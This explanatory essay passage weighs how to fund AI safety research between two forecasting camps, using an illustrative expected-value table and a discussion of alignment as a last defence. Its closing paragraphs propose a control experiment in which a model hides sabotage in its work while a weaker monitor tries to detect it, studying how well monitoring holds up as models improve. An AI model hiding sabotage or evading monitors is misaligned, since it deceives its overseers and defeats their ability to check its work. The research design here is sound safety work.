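Their main complaint is that real-world evidence is missing. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm, takes its entries from news reports, so a dramatic failure at a famous company is much more likely to appear than a thousand less visible errors in benefit offices. They want researchers to look for incidents systematically and, in some cases, laws requiring companies to report them.

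They also recommend *adversarial collaborations*, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. Each side can object to the method before seeing the result, which makes it harder to dismiss an unwelcome answer later. Policymakers could also tell researchers which evidence would affect their decisions. Some have already done this by asking for studies of *marginal risk*, which for an open model is the danger it adds beyond what people could do without it.

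Narayanan and Kapoor list research on AI risks among the policies that would help even if they are wrong about AI's future. Accepting their view is therefore no reason to cut the budget for safety research, though it is a reason to spend some of the money differently.

Research that helps in both possible futures can be the best choice for someone who is unsure, even if it isn't the best choice in either. Suppose a funder can support one of three projects and gives strong AGI a 20 percent chance. The benefits in this example are invented:

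| Project | Benefit if AI stays normal | Benefit if strong AGI arrives | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study of real misuse | 6 | 2 | 5.2 |
| Scalable oversight | 5 | 10 | 6.0 |
| Alignment of far-superhuman systems | 0 | 20 | 4.0 |

With these numbers, scalable oversight is the best choice for anyone who puts the chance of strong AGI between about 11 and 33 percent. Misuse research is the best choice below that range, and alignment research is the best choice above it. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to putting any probability on strong AGI, but a funder who refuses to estimate one still has to decide how to divide the money.

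The joint statement doesn't settle how to divide the research budget. Endorsing an area doesn't commit anyone to funding it, and people who agree on a list may disagree strongly about whether an area deserves one percent of the budget or half of it.

### Alignment as one help among several or the last one left

Both sides agree that alignment shouldn't be the last or only defence against misaligned AI, and that people need controls that work without it. Narayanan and Kapoor see alignment as helpful but expect other controls to help manage AI's effects too. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree about weaker systems, but they think alignment is extremely important for strong AGI because they expect the other controls to fail as AI becomes more superhuman.

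Neglecting alignment could do far more harm than overinvesting in it, because society may have no defence left if the other controls fail. If those controls would have held anyway, heavy investment in alignment wastes money and skilled researchers' time, although some of the results will still make ordinary AI more reliable. This is a good reason to fund more alignment research than Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast alone would justify. It doesn't justify cutting basic precautions to fund alignment, since a company that can't contain today's agents may not get the chance to align later ones.

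Researchers can partly test whether controls weaken as AI improves. They could instruct a model to hide a small act of sabotage in its work, ask a less capable monitor to find it, and repeat the experiment with each new generation of models. If the monitor caught 95 of 100 attempts by a model of its own generation, 90 by a model one generation ahead and 60 by one two generations ahead, that pattern would support the *AI 2027* forecasters. If the monitor kept catching about 95 however far ahead the other model was, Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence would look much better founded.

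The two sides have said they are working together on measures that could show which future is approaching, and an experiment like this could be one of them. It couldn't fully settle the dispute, because nobody can yet test a system far more capable than people. But if the catch rate were already falling from one generation of models to the next, developers would have a strong reason to make progress on alignment before giving newer ones more freedom.
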